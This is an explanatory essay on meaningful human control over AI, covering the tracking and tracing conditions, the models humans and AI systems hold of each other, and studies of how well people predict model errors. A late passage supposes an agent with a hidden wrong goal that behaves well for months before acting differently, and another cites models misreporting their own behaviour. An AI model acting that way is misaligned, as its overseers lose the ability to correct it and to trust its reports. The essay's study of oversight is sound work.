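# Human Models of AI and AI Models of Humans in Meaningful Human Control

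## Meaningful human control and the two directions of representation

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should keep enough control over autonomous systems to be properly responsible for what those systems do. "Autonomous" here covers any machine that works towards a goal for a while without a person directing each step, such as a missile that picks its own target, a self-driving car or a program that screens job applicants. The idea comes from arms control, and philosophers and engineers have since applied it to road traffic, surgery, medical diagnosis and hiring.

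*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), an influential account, requires that humans and AI agents hold "appropriate and mutually compatible representations". This combines two requirements, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Overseers, the people with a duty to direct, supervise or correct an AI system, have to understand the system, and the system has to carry some usable information about its overseers.

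### The responsibility gap

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a 2016 crash in which a car in autonomous mode misclassified a large white truck as sky, and its driver died. It is hard to say who should be held responsible. The driver was not steering, no engineer intended the error, and the manufacturer could argue that drivers ought to watch the road.

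A responsibility gap occurs when a harm happens and no identifiable person meets the conditions for being responsible for it, because designers, training data and users each contributed a part. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with robot swarms in emergencies, summarises four types that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly be blamed. In moral and public accountability gaps, nobody can explain why the harm happened. An active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when nobody is in a position to prevent it.

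Putting a person next to the machine does not close these gaps by itself. The same study describes the "moral crumple zone", in which the human nearest the system takes the blame for failures that the wider organisation produced, typically because the human's job had shrunk to rubber-stamping. Responsibility can therefore wrongly fall on nobody or on someone who never had the means to do better.

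AI makes both errors more likely, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give several reasons. Systems that learn can behave in ways nobody can predict precisely, and even their programmers may struggle to explain a given decision. Many users with different levels of expertise interact with the same system, so none of them feels morally engaged. With little supervision, people may notice the damage only in hindsight.

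### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to limit harm from weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. The UK government had told parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and stated that this could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two statements and concluded that a promise of "human control" meant very little without further explanation. Somebody always sets some parameters before a weapon flies, so a human is always in control in a minimal sense.

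Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks and listed its minimum requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon and why the system has suggested a particular object as a target. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements cover what people must know, do and answer for, but they don't include the weapon representing anything about its operator.

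It remained unclear exactly what humans should control. Later that year, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked at what point control over a weapon stops being meaningful. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, observed that people were already using the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks", so some could take it to mean control over whole weapon systems and others control over their critical functions.

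Diplomats still use the term "meaningful human control" and disagree about it. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Three days later, the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they gave a group of experts two more years to draft an instrument and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding.

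### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the principle of meaningful human control had wide support but no detailed theory of what it meant, which left engineers with nothing to design for. They began with cases of empty control, such as a person "in the loop" who only presses a button by reflex when a light goes on. A person can also affect the outcome without controlling it in the relevant sense, for instance because they do not understand what the system can do. Criminal law has long reflected this by usually requiring knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity as well as causation.

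Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew a better notion of control from the philosophy of free will, specifically John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of "guidance control". On that theory, a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced the decision meets two conditions. It must respond to reasons, so that strong enough reasons to act otherwise would have led to a different action in a good range of cases. It must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing, for example. Fischer and Ravizza had in mind mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the mechanism to include machines, operators and the organisation around them, and adapted both conditions to that larger system.

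The tracking condition requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A thermometer tracks the temperature of a room, since its mercury would have stood lower had the room been colder and does not move if only the humidity changes. A good record so far is therefore not enough to show that a system meets the condition, which depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolf photographs turned out to have snow in them, and the classifier was tracking the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

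To pass this test, an autonomous system must respond both to the morally relevant facts, such as whether there are children near the target, and to the relevant people's reasons for acting or holding back. The condition allows these to be the reasons of a designer or legislator rather than the operator, and they don't have to be good reasons. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have the weapon under meaningful control, and is culpable because of that control.

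The tracing condition requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a proper technical and moral understanding in at least one person who designs or interacts with it. The condition is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but earlier chose to drink, knowing they would drive. For an autonomous system, at least one person must (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and (b) understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. How much understanding (a) requires is itself a hard question.

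The same person must satisfy both clauses at the same time. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility, but poor training has given them a mistaken picture of the weapon, and they overestimate it. Between them, the two groups have all the required understanding, but no one person does, so tracing fails and a responsibility gap opens even though no one has been malicious or especially careless.

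*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) restates both conditions for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, and finds the conditions harder to meet than their first formulations suggested. One difficulty is that an agent can track proximal reasons, those close to a single action, perfectly and still fail to track distal ones, such as the plans and values behind the action. For example, it could follow every instruction its user types and still produce a result the user never wanted.

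### Four properties, and a closer look at one

Tracking and tracing say what has to be true of a controlled system. They say little about how to build one. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of thirteen from engineering, computer science, philosophy and design that included van den Hoven, proposed four properties to close that distance:

1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain, a stated range of situations in which it both can operate and morally ought to, and the AI agent keeps within it.
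2. Human and AI agents hold "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" of the system they make up together, and of its context.
3. The relevant humans and AI agents have the ability and the authority to control the system, so that the humans can act upon their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect the actions of the AI agents to actions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

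The third appears in advice for software teams. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses it to argue that an organisation should not hold someone responsible for an AI agent's mistake if that person lacked the authority to stop the agent, access to the relevant information, or time to step in.

In the second property, a representation is a state in a person or a machine that carries information about something and helps to predict it or to choose what to do. A person's representation is usually called a "mental model". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that such models let an agent describe, explain and predict the behaviour of the system, and decide which actions to take. A driver with a mental model of an automated car can describe what it is doing (keeping its lane), explain why it has just slowed (the van ahead braked) and predict what it will do next (hand back control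 at the roadworks). Based on that prediction, the driver moves a hand towards the wheel.

The property requires humans and AI agents to represent each other, among other things, because both must represent "the human-AI system and its context", and that system consists of the humans and the AI agents. Read on its own, the property seems to give both parties a single thing to represent. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* (2022), the university's summary for a general audience, also keeps it as a single requirement.

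Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that design choices should help AI agents to "build and maintain representations of the humans and their reasons" and help people to "form mental models of AI agents" and of the system as a whole. Their suggestions for helping people include training, interfaces that suit the way people take in information, and "glass-box" designs whose decisions an operator can follow. Their suggestions for AI agents include models of human behaviour that researchers have tested against real people, and inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infers what someone wants from what they do. They doubt that inverse reinforcement learning will be enough on its own, since people depart systematically from the rationality it assumes.

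How much to represent is a design decision for both human models of AI and AI models of humans. A car may need to represent only a pedestrian's position and path, or it may also need to represent their age and intentions. In hiring, it is crucial to represent what "competence" means for a particular job. Applicants, employers and the algorithm can all use different definitions without anyone noticing.

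Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use "shared" and "mutually compatible" more or less interchangeably, although two models can be compatible without being the same. They illustrate incompatibility with a case in which the driver believes the car is in control while the car's software represents the driver as in control, so nobody is driving.

### A notation for the models

To keep the two directions apart, let H be a human overseer and A an AI system. A model is written with its owner first and its object in brackets, so H(A) is the human's model of the AI and A(H) is the AI's model of the human.

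| Notation | Reads as | Example with an automated car |
|---|---|---|
| H(A) | the human's model of the AI | the driver expects the car to struggle in fog |
| A(H) | the AI's model of the human | the car classifies the driver as drowsy |
| A(H(A)) | the AI's model of the human's model of the AI | the car estimates that the driver expects it to brake |
| H(A(H)) | the human's model of the AI's model of the human | the driver assumes that the car can tell when she looks away |

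The models in the first two rows are first-order and those in the last two are second-order. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not name the second-order kind, but they say that an AI agent's representations may include how humans perceive it, and that a system can use its own movements to test whether a person has noticed what it is about to do. A second-order model is accurate when it matches the other party's model, even if that model is wrong. For example, if a driver overestimates a car's abilities and the car correctly estimates this, the car's A(H(A)) is accurate even though the driver's H(A) is not.

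### One car, two failures

The running example in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues is a conditionally automated car. It keeps its lane, detects objects, responds to other road users and, in normal conditions, completes a whole trip without help. The driver may let go of the wheel but must supervise constantly and take over when the car requests it with a visual alert and a loud signal. The car does not monitor the driver's state, which is a weakness in A(H). The manufacturer also emphasizes the autonomous features in its advertising, which is a threat to H(A). One can vary the example to isolate either problem.

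Suppose a driver has read the manual and knows that her car copes with a clear motorway, that it may fail at roadworks, and that supervising it is her job. Her H(A) is sound. Half an hour into the trip, she looks down at a message on her phone, and the car does not detect that she has stopped watching the road. Whoever set the timing of the car's alert had to assume something about how quickly a driver can respond. If they assumed an attentive driver, the car has an implicit A(H) that never varies and is correct only when the driver happens to be attentive. At the roadworks, the alert then gives her too little time to respond, although it would be enough for a driver who was watching the road.

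The car might also have a camera that follows the driver's eyes and posture. Its driver, who believed the advertisements, expects it to brake for anything he can see. He is awake and looking at the road, and the car represents this correctly. A lorry is standing in the lane ahead, and the car's object recognition misses it. The driver sees the lorry in plenty of time but waits for the car to brake. The monitoring system detects an attentive driver, so it raises no alarm. H(A) is badly wrong in this case, even though A(H) is sound.

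A car that read its driver well would also detect his mistaken belief. This accurate A(H(A)) could be useful, because it would give the car a reason to warn him, but he would still be mistaken until something corrected his belief. The remedies also differ. A better manual would not help the woman with the phone, who already understands the car, and a better camera would not help the man who is waiting for the brakes.

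The cases also differ on the two conditions of control, tracking and tracing. The first driver meets the technical half of tracing, but the car does not respond when she stops supervising. The second driver does not meet it, so tracing depends on finding someone else, perhaps a designer, who knows the car's limits and accepts responsibility for its behaviour. Tracking may not always need an A(H), since a thermometer tracks temperature without anything most people would call a model of the room.

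### How strong the requirement is

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues "deem" their four properties "necessary from a design perspective", by which they mean that a system completely missing one of them is not under meaningful human control. They do not claim that the four together guarantee such control. Each property comes in degrees and has several dimensions, and they expect an improvement on any of them to bring better tracking or tracing, and so more control. They leave the question of how much is enough in a given setting to close study of that setting.

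The group made the list by brainstorming solutions that might satisfy tracking and tracing, then sorting the ideas into themes. "Necessary" is therefore an informed design judgement, not something derived from the two conditions. It is also ambiguous for the second property, which could be a matter of degree or could require representation in both directions. If overseers understand a system very well but the system represents nothing about them, it may have a fair amount of the property on the first reading, but it completely lacks one of the two required halves on the second. The wording favours the second, stricter reading, since "human and AI agents" are jointly its subject. Article 36's 2013 list fits only the looser reading, because it sets requirements for operators but none for what the weapon represents about them.

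## What overseers must understand about an AI system's capabilities, limits and goals

Tracing requires at least one person to understand a system, or be in a position to understand it. The requirement does not specify how far several people can share that understanding or how deep it has to be.

### Who has to understand the system

Overseers may need to know a lot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, of what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The general has to compare the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power with those of human-operated weapons, and judge whether it can comply with the laws of war in that particular battlespace. The general must also consider whether the mission calls for closer supervision, whether staff could deactivate the weapon immediately,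 whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how much training its operators have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this just because official procedures require it.

No general could verify every item personally, and tracing doesn't require that. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that can swerve the plane out of danger, and pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency but can override it. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a pilot has a duty to check in advance that the cockpit will allow her to do what she ought to, or to have others check it for her. She must rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them did their part badly, responsibility for an accident may trace back to that person instead of the pilot. Designers are also obliged not to make such checks unduly difficult.

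So people can divide the technical knowledge among themselves, but somebody who accepts responsibility for the system also needs a working understanding of it, which was missing in the earlier case of the programmers and commanders. The pilot needs to know that the software can be wrong, in what circumstances, and how to overrule it, but she need not know how it calculates a manoeuvre.

Being "in a position to understand" should also require having enough time. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes recruiters who use HireVue, a system that scores recorded job interviews. The recruiters could watch a recording and judge the candidate themselves, but they have so little time for each decision that they rely on the score. It would be odd to say they understand the system's judgements just because the recordings exist.

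An overseer's model of a system, H(A), meets the human-to-AI requirement in a given setting if it lets her predict the system's behaviour well enough to decide when to use, check or stop it. How accurate her predictions must be depends on the stakes, and her model may no longer meet the requirement after the next software update.

### Capabilities, limits and goals

Researchers who study how people use computers usually define a person's mental model of an AI system more narrowly than human control requires. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, defines it as the user's understanding of a system's strengths, weaknesses and "the boundaries of its errors". That covers capabilities and limits, which may be enough for a translation tool. If a system takes many actions on its own, the overseer also needs to know which goals it tends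 to pursue.

An overseer who overestimates an AI system's capabilities will give it tasks it cannot perform and accept the results. This is a form of overreliance, or relying on a system more than its performance justifies. If she underestimates the system, she will do work by hand that it would have done better, or intervene when nothing is wrong. Needless intervention can be as dangerous as overreliance. For example, a pilot who overrides a correct avoidance manoeuvre may steer back into the other plane's path.

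A system's limits include where and when it fails, and restrictions on what it can reach. Knowing that a system is right 95% of the time helps people decide whether to buy it, but does not help them identify the 5% of cases where it is wrong. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a user who knows that a coding agent can read files but wrongly believes that it cannot read those listed in a .gitignore. A .gitignore lists files that a version-control program should leave out of a project's shared history, often including files that contain passwords. The user may therefore send sensitive data to another company without realising it.

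A system's goals are what it is disposed to pursue across a range of circumstances, whether or not it wants anything. As with the classifier that tracked snow, past success cannot establish what the goal is. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes a neural network that might sort images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information included in them by mistake. An overseer who mistakenly believes the system shares her goal will trust it in cases where their goals differ. If she instead sees a bad goal where there is none, she will abandon or constantly interrupt a useful system.

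Overseers cannot reliably find out what a system would do by asking it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a paper on language models' self-descriptions, lists several ways a model can fail to predict its own behaviour. The model may confabulate, repeat a view of itself learned from other people's descriptions, or consistently misreport. All three can produce the same transcript, so telling them apart requires evidence beyond the model's behaviour.

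Reading the system's instructions helps somewhat more. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants read a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour, and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy. Their predictions correlated with measurements taken inside the model for all fifteen traits that could be analysed. But they overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones, which is a more serious error for an overseer than the reverse.

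### Prediction as the test of understanding

A person can talk fluently about a system and still have a bad model of it, so a better test is to ask her what the system will do in new cases and compare her answers with what it does. Researchers also use interviews, drawings, card sorting and thinking aloud, but as Sanchez and colleagues point out, each method is based on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so the results are hard to compare. An advantage of testing prediction is that overseers also have to predict what the system will do when they decide whether to step in.

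*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) gives some support for this test. Participants whose mental model fully matched an algorithm's true objective predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy on average, and those with a close match reached 90%. Finding the right model was harder. When the algorithm was "available, compact, and aligned", 61% of participants had a close or complete match, compared with less than 1% in the other conditions.

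However, 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of the behaviour correctly with a model that had little or nothing to do with the algorithm's real objective. An overseer can pass an easy test for the wrong reasons, as the wolf classifier did. The new cases must therefore be ones where rival models disagree. Someone who thinks the classifier relies on ears and muzzles will predict its output as well as someone who knows it relies on snow, until they see a husky in the snow. Testing an overseer's model of a system's limits requires unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. Testing their model of its goals requires situations where the intended goal and a plausible alternative lead to different actions, and some of those are hard to stage.

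### A worked example

Suppose an overseer is responsible for 1,000 decisions on benefit claims, 50 of which are wrong. She has time to check 100, and a check always reveals whether a decision is right. She checks only the decisions she expects to be wrong, so the number of errors she catches depends on how accurate her model of the system's limits is.

| Her model of the system's limits | Errors among the 100 she checks | Errors she misses |
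|---|---|---|
| Good | 45 | 5 |
| Poor | 10 | 40 |
| None (she picks at random) | 5 | 45 |

The numbers of errors found are assumed, except in the last row, where 100 random checks find 5 errors on average. The effort is the same in each row. An overseer in the last row could know the system's overall accuracy exactly and still miss nine errors in ten. Overconfident overseers miss more errors because they check fewer decisions. If the overseer with the poor model expected only 20 decisions to be wrong and checked only those, with the same success rate, she would find 2 errors and miss 48.

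Her model cannot replace the checks, either. Suppose each decision is a yes or no, and she reverses all 100 suspect decisions without checking them. With the good model, she corrects 45 errors but creates 55 new ones, which leaves 60 wrong decisions. With the poor model, she ends up with 130. Both are worse than the 50 errors she would have had if she had left the system alone. Reversing every suspect decision reduces errors only if more than half of them are wrong.

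### How accurate people's models are

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers also extracted the model's own confidence (the probability it assigned internally to its answer), which participants did not see.

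The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' internal confidence therefore contained usable information about their errors, but most of it did not reach the people reading the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' overall accuracy.

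If the overseer with 1,000 decisions checked the 100 she found most suspicious, an AUC of 0.59 would let her find roughly 8 of the 50 errors, barely more than the 5 she would find by checking 100 at random. With an AUC of 0.78, she would find about 19 or 20. These estimates assume that her suspicion of right decisions and her suspicion of wrong ones both follow bell curves of the same width.

Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at judging whether answers were correct. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a statement of the model's confidence. These results probably understate what experts can do, because most participants lacked specialist knowledge. The researchers also picked questions to cover the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like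 these, which also gives users fewer chances to learn where the mistakes are.

People rarely see a system attempt everything they want to use it for, so they have to generalise from a few examples. To study how they do this, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. This produced 18,972 examples covering 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on the data, which predicted that people would change their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

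A more capable system can do worse when people choose which questions to give it. For example, one model might answer all arithmetic questions correctly and nothing else. A second might also answer every question on multivariable calculus, but none on single-variable calculus. The second is better by any fixed test. But a user may sensibly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic and that the second can do all of mathematics. If the three topics then come up equally often, the user will give the second model all the questions, and it will get a third of them wrong. The user will give the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it will get none wrong.

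Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models by how well people's expectations would match the models' answers, with the score depending on how bad a wrong answer would be. GPT-4 came first, with 0.569, for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than wrong, but last, with 0.379, for a user who requires 99% confidence. The differences at the 99% threshold were small (the best model scored 0.392), and the expectations came from the trained predictor, not directly from people. The result is therefore decent evidence that a more capable model is not always more predictable, but much weaker evidence that larger models are generally worse in high-stakes use.

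Feedback on true scores reduces people's tendency to rate AI systems above equally capable humans, but doesn't eliminate it. In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate both their own score and that of a partner, either an AI system or another person (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). Participants who never learned the true scores rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, but another person only 0.8 points above. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, but after all 16 sets they still rated accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than human partners, although the experimenters had matched the two for performance.

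Participants in that experiment also expected the AI's ability to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes a "general intelligence bias" from earlier research, a tendency to see an AI agent as a single, unified intelligence even when the evidence suggests otherwise. It also reports that people tend to decide that a language model either can or cannot do something. This all-or-nothing view is a poor guide to a system's limits, because overseers have to anticipate failures at tasks the system usually does well.

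Software developers who work with coding agents seem to understand them in more detail. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) reports that developers valued the agents' breadth of knowledge but knew that the agents are bad at learning on the job. Users who thought they knew less than the agent tended to treat it as an expert or tutor, so the people least able to catch an agent's errors may be the most inclined to defer to it.

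### Whether it helps to know how a system works

A natural response to these results is to teach people more about how AI systems work. Researchers distinguish a functional mental model, which covers how to use a system, from a structural one, which also covers how it works inside. Evidence from other technologies suggests that structural knowledge helps. For example, drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it when it is unsafe than drivers who only know which buttons to press.

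Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested this with an AI writing assistant. They randomly assigned 48 people with little experience of such tools to watch one of two videos. One explained how to use the assistant, and the other also explained how it generated suggestions. Everyone then wrote a job application letter with the assistant under time pressure. The researchers had planted spelling or grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions.

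The people who saw the longer video learned more about the system, but their letters contained more language errors (d = 0.67, a moderate effect). Rismani and colleagues had expected them to write better letters. These people also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. One possible explanation is overtrust, meaning that people who felt they understood the assistant may have relied on it more than they should have.

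The study does not show that understanding is harmful. The comparison of accepted suggestions was exploratory, the two groups' letters did not differ in relevance, flow or tone, and the results of an eight-person pilot had pointed in the opposite direction. More importantly, the researchers inserted the mistakes at a fixed rate, so knowing how a language model produces text could not help participants predict them. The video added to participants' knowledge of the mechanism but not of its limits, which is the knowledge that matters for oversight. An explanation also has to fit what the particular overseer needs to decide.

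### The objection that nobody can understand an opaque system

The philosopher Paul Humphreys has a more basic worry, which is that a process can be essentially opaque to a person. This means that, given her nature, she cannot know everything about it that matters for judging its results. Deep neural networks seem to fit this description because they build their own internal representations, which often do not correspond to any concept that people use. Ratti reconstructs the argument in terms of tracking and tracing, adapted to scientific research. If scientists cannot follow how a network reaches its results, they cannot trace its behaviour, and if they cannot tell what it responds to, they cannot establish that it tracks the right things.

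The tracing condition requires an understanding of capabilities and effects, which is less demanding than complete knowledge of the process. If it required complete knowledge, no large neural network could be under meaningful human control. Ratti also treats control as a matter of degree and argues that Humphreys neglects parts of machine learning that scientists still control.

Another reply is to judge an algorithm by its track record rather than its inner workings. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) defends the view that a high frequency of accurate outputs is evidence that an algorithm is reliable. Humphreys objects that an extreme error should count against an algorithm however rare it is. In Durán's version, the grounds for trust lie outside the algorithm, so they do not depend on making it transparent. These grounds may be enough to justify using a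 system, but they are not enough for oversight, since a record of 95% accuracy puts the overseer in the last row of the table above.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp offer a reply that fits oversight better. They start from epistemic dependence, which arises when a user cannot easily verify a system's outputs independently. Transparency does not necessarily end this dependence. If an algorithm flips a coin to choose between two answers, a user can understand it completely and still have no idea whether its answer is right. She needs information that shows when to doubt the output, which philosophers call a defeater.

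There are two main types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the output is false. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the system is unreliable in this particular case, whether or not the output is true. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of a program that decides from the images in a video whether it shows a cat or a dog. If the program answers "cat", the sound of barking would be a rebutting defeater, and a map showing that the program relied mostly on pixels of grass would be an undercutting one.

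Formally, let C be the system's claim, E the fact that the system made it, and D the defeater. D rebuts C if it lowers the probability of C both on its own and in combination with E. To define undercutting, one needs a measure of how strongly E supports C, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use this one:

log [ p(E | C) / p(E | not C) ]

D undercuts the claim if this quantity is smaller once D is known.

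Suppose that one benefit application in 20 is fraudulent, and that an algorithm flags 90% of fraudulent applications and 5% of honest ones. A flag then multiplies the odds of fraud by 18, which raises the probability from 5% to about 49%. An official reviewing a flagged application then learns that it is unlike anything in the algorithm's training data, and that for such unusual cases the algorithm flags 60% of fraudulent applications and 40% of honest ones. The flag now multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so the probability of fraud is about 7%. The official has good reason not to act on the flag alone, despite having learned nothing about the applicant's honesty or the inside of the algorithm.

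Defeaters have prevented disaster before, but they have to reach the person who decides in time. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles with the highest level of certainty. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction rather than an attack, because he distrusted the system and reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes missed the defeaters available to them. They shot down a civilian airliner, killing 290 people, while a screen elsewhere in the room showed that the plane was climbing, not descending to attack.

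Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's main modern case is the Dutch tax agency, which from 2013 used an algorithm to score benefit applications for fraud risk. The algorithm wrongly labelled many people with dual nationality as potential fraudsters, and the affair was an important reason the Dutch cabinet resigned in 2021. An official was formally responsible for deciding whom to investigate, but managers had deliberately given officials as little information as possible. At this stage, officials saw only whether the system had flagged an application as suspicious. The agency could have shown them when an application was unusual, or whether changing only the applicant's nationality would have changed the result. It could also have let applicants submit evidence that the system had not used.

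A second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues gives the idea some support. They had the language models express low, medium or high confidence in their answers. When they analysed only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not become more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to find a better one. An undercutting defeater often leaves a user in this position, so an overseer who receives one also needs a fallback, such as an expert to consult or a safe way to halt the process.

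An overseer can also learn to recognise a system's limits from information about the task, without examining the system's inner workings. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants played a mission commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars with advice from an AI system. The experiment was run with 90 people and a system that was always right, then with 90 people and a system that was right 60% of the time and failed under a condition participants did not know about. People who first saw information about satellites, weather and the angle of entry were better at recognising where the system went wrong, and their trust in it was more appropriate.

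The defeater reply therefore answers the opacity objection where limits are concerned, but defeaters take time to consider, and too many could lead to worse decisions. They also shift part of the burden of understanding to designers, who have to work out in advance how a system might fail. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that designers look for general inaccuracy, changes in the data since training, missing information, bias and spurious correlations. They consider spurious correlations by far the hardest to design for, because recognizing one often requires outside scientific knowledge.

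Defeaters help overseers less in understanding a system's goals, because they work best when each output can be questioned before anyone acts on it. An agent with the wrong goal may behave for months as one with the right goal would, then act differently before a warning reaches anyone. Its overseers would need to have tested it beforehand in situations where the two goals lead to different actions. It is easy to show a classifier a photo of a husky in the snow, but much harder to stage a realistic chance for an agent to misuse a company's accounts.

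## What an AI system must represent of its overseers' intentions, knowledge and authority

Overseers need to convey their wishes to a system as well as understand it, and the AI-to-human requirement covers this need. A system's model of its overseers, A(H), meets the requirement in a given setting if it contains enough information about their intentions, knowledge and authority for the system to act differently whenever a difference in any of these should affect what it does.

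The information can be explicit, such as an entry in a table of permissions, or implicit, as in the car alert whose timing assumes an attentive driver. The test is whether the system's behaviour changes when one fact about the overseer changes and the rest of the situation stays the same. The car fails this test for attention because its alert has the same timing whether or not the driver is attentive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that AI agents should account for people's physical and cognitive limits and be able to update their representations, because people's reasons change over time and between contexts.

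Intentions, knowledge and authority need separate treatment because a system can be right about one and wrong about another. For example, a care robot might correctly represent that a patient wants her pills and that only the nurse may change the dose, but fail to represent that the patient has forgotten she took them an hour ago.

### Proximal and distal reasons

An action usually has several reasons behind it. A car may steer right because its driver intends to leave the motorway, is going home, wants an early night and wants to do well at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, use this example to introduce a scale that orders reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. The intention to steer right is a proximal reason, while the plan to get home and the goal of doing well at work are increasingly distal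 ones.

Distal reasons are usually more complex than proximal ones and further from the action in time. A plan to go home contains many smaller intentions to turn, brake or change lane. Only the relative order in time matters, so a long delay does not make a reason distal. If someone on Earth steers a Mars rover away from a crater, the rover responds about 14 minutes late, but still to a proximal reason. People can also have a distal reason without any proximal ones, as taxi passengers do when they name a destination and leave the route to the driver. The most distal reasons often belong to someone other than the user, such as a government that expresses its reasons through traffic law.

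Ordinary controls are good at conveying proximal reasons. In the fatal 2016 crash, the car would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal in time. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that two of his intentions had come into conflict. He meant to leave the driving to the car, as he showed by not touching the controls for a long time, and he also meant to arrive safely. The car did not detect the lorry or the driver's inability to step in. If it had detected that he was unable to step in, it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a control gap, because the driver had stopped carrying out his own general intention and the car could not always carry it out for him.

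Agents that take instructions in ordinary language face a similar problem. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to "take care of my travel". The agent may misunderstand what the person meant and then act on that misunderstanding. It therefore needs some representation of the purposes behind the request, such as arriving rested for a meeting. But a system can also go wrong by giving such distal reasons too much weight. For example, a driver who wants an early night may still choose the scenic route. When her immediate instruction seems to conflict with her broader plan, asking her is usually safer than deciding which she really meant.

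### Reasons that move people and reasons they ought to follow

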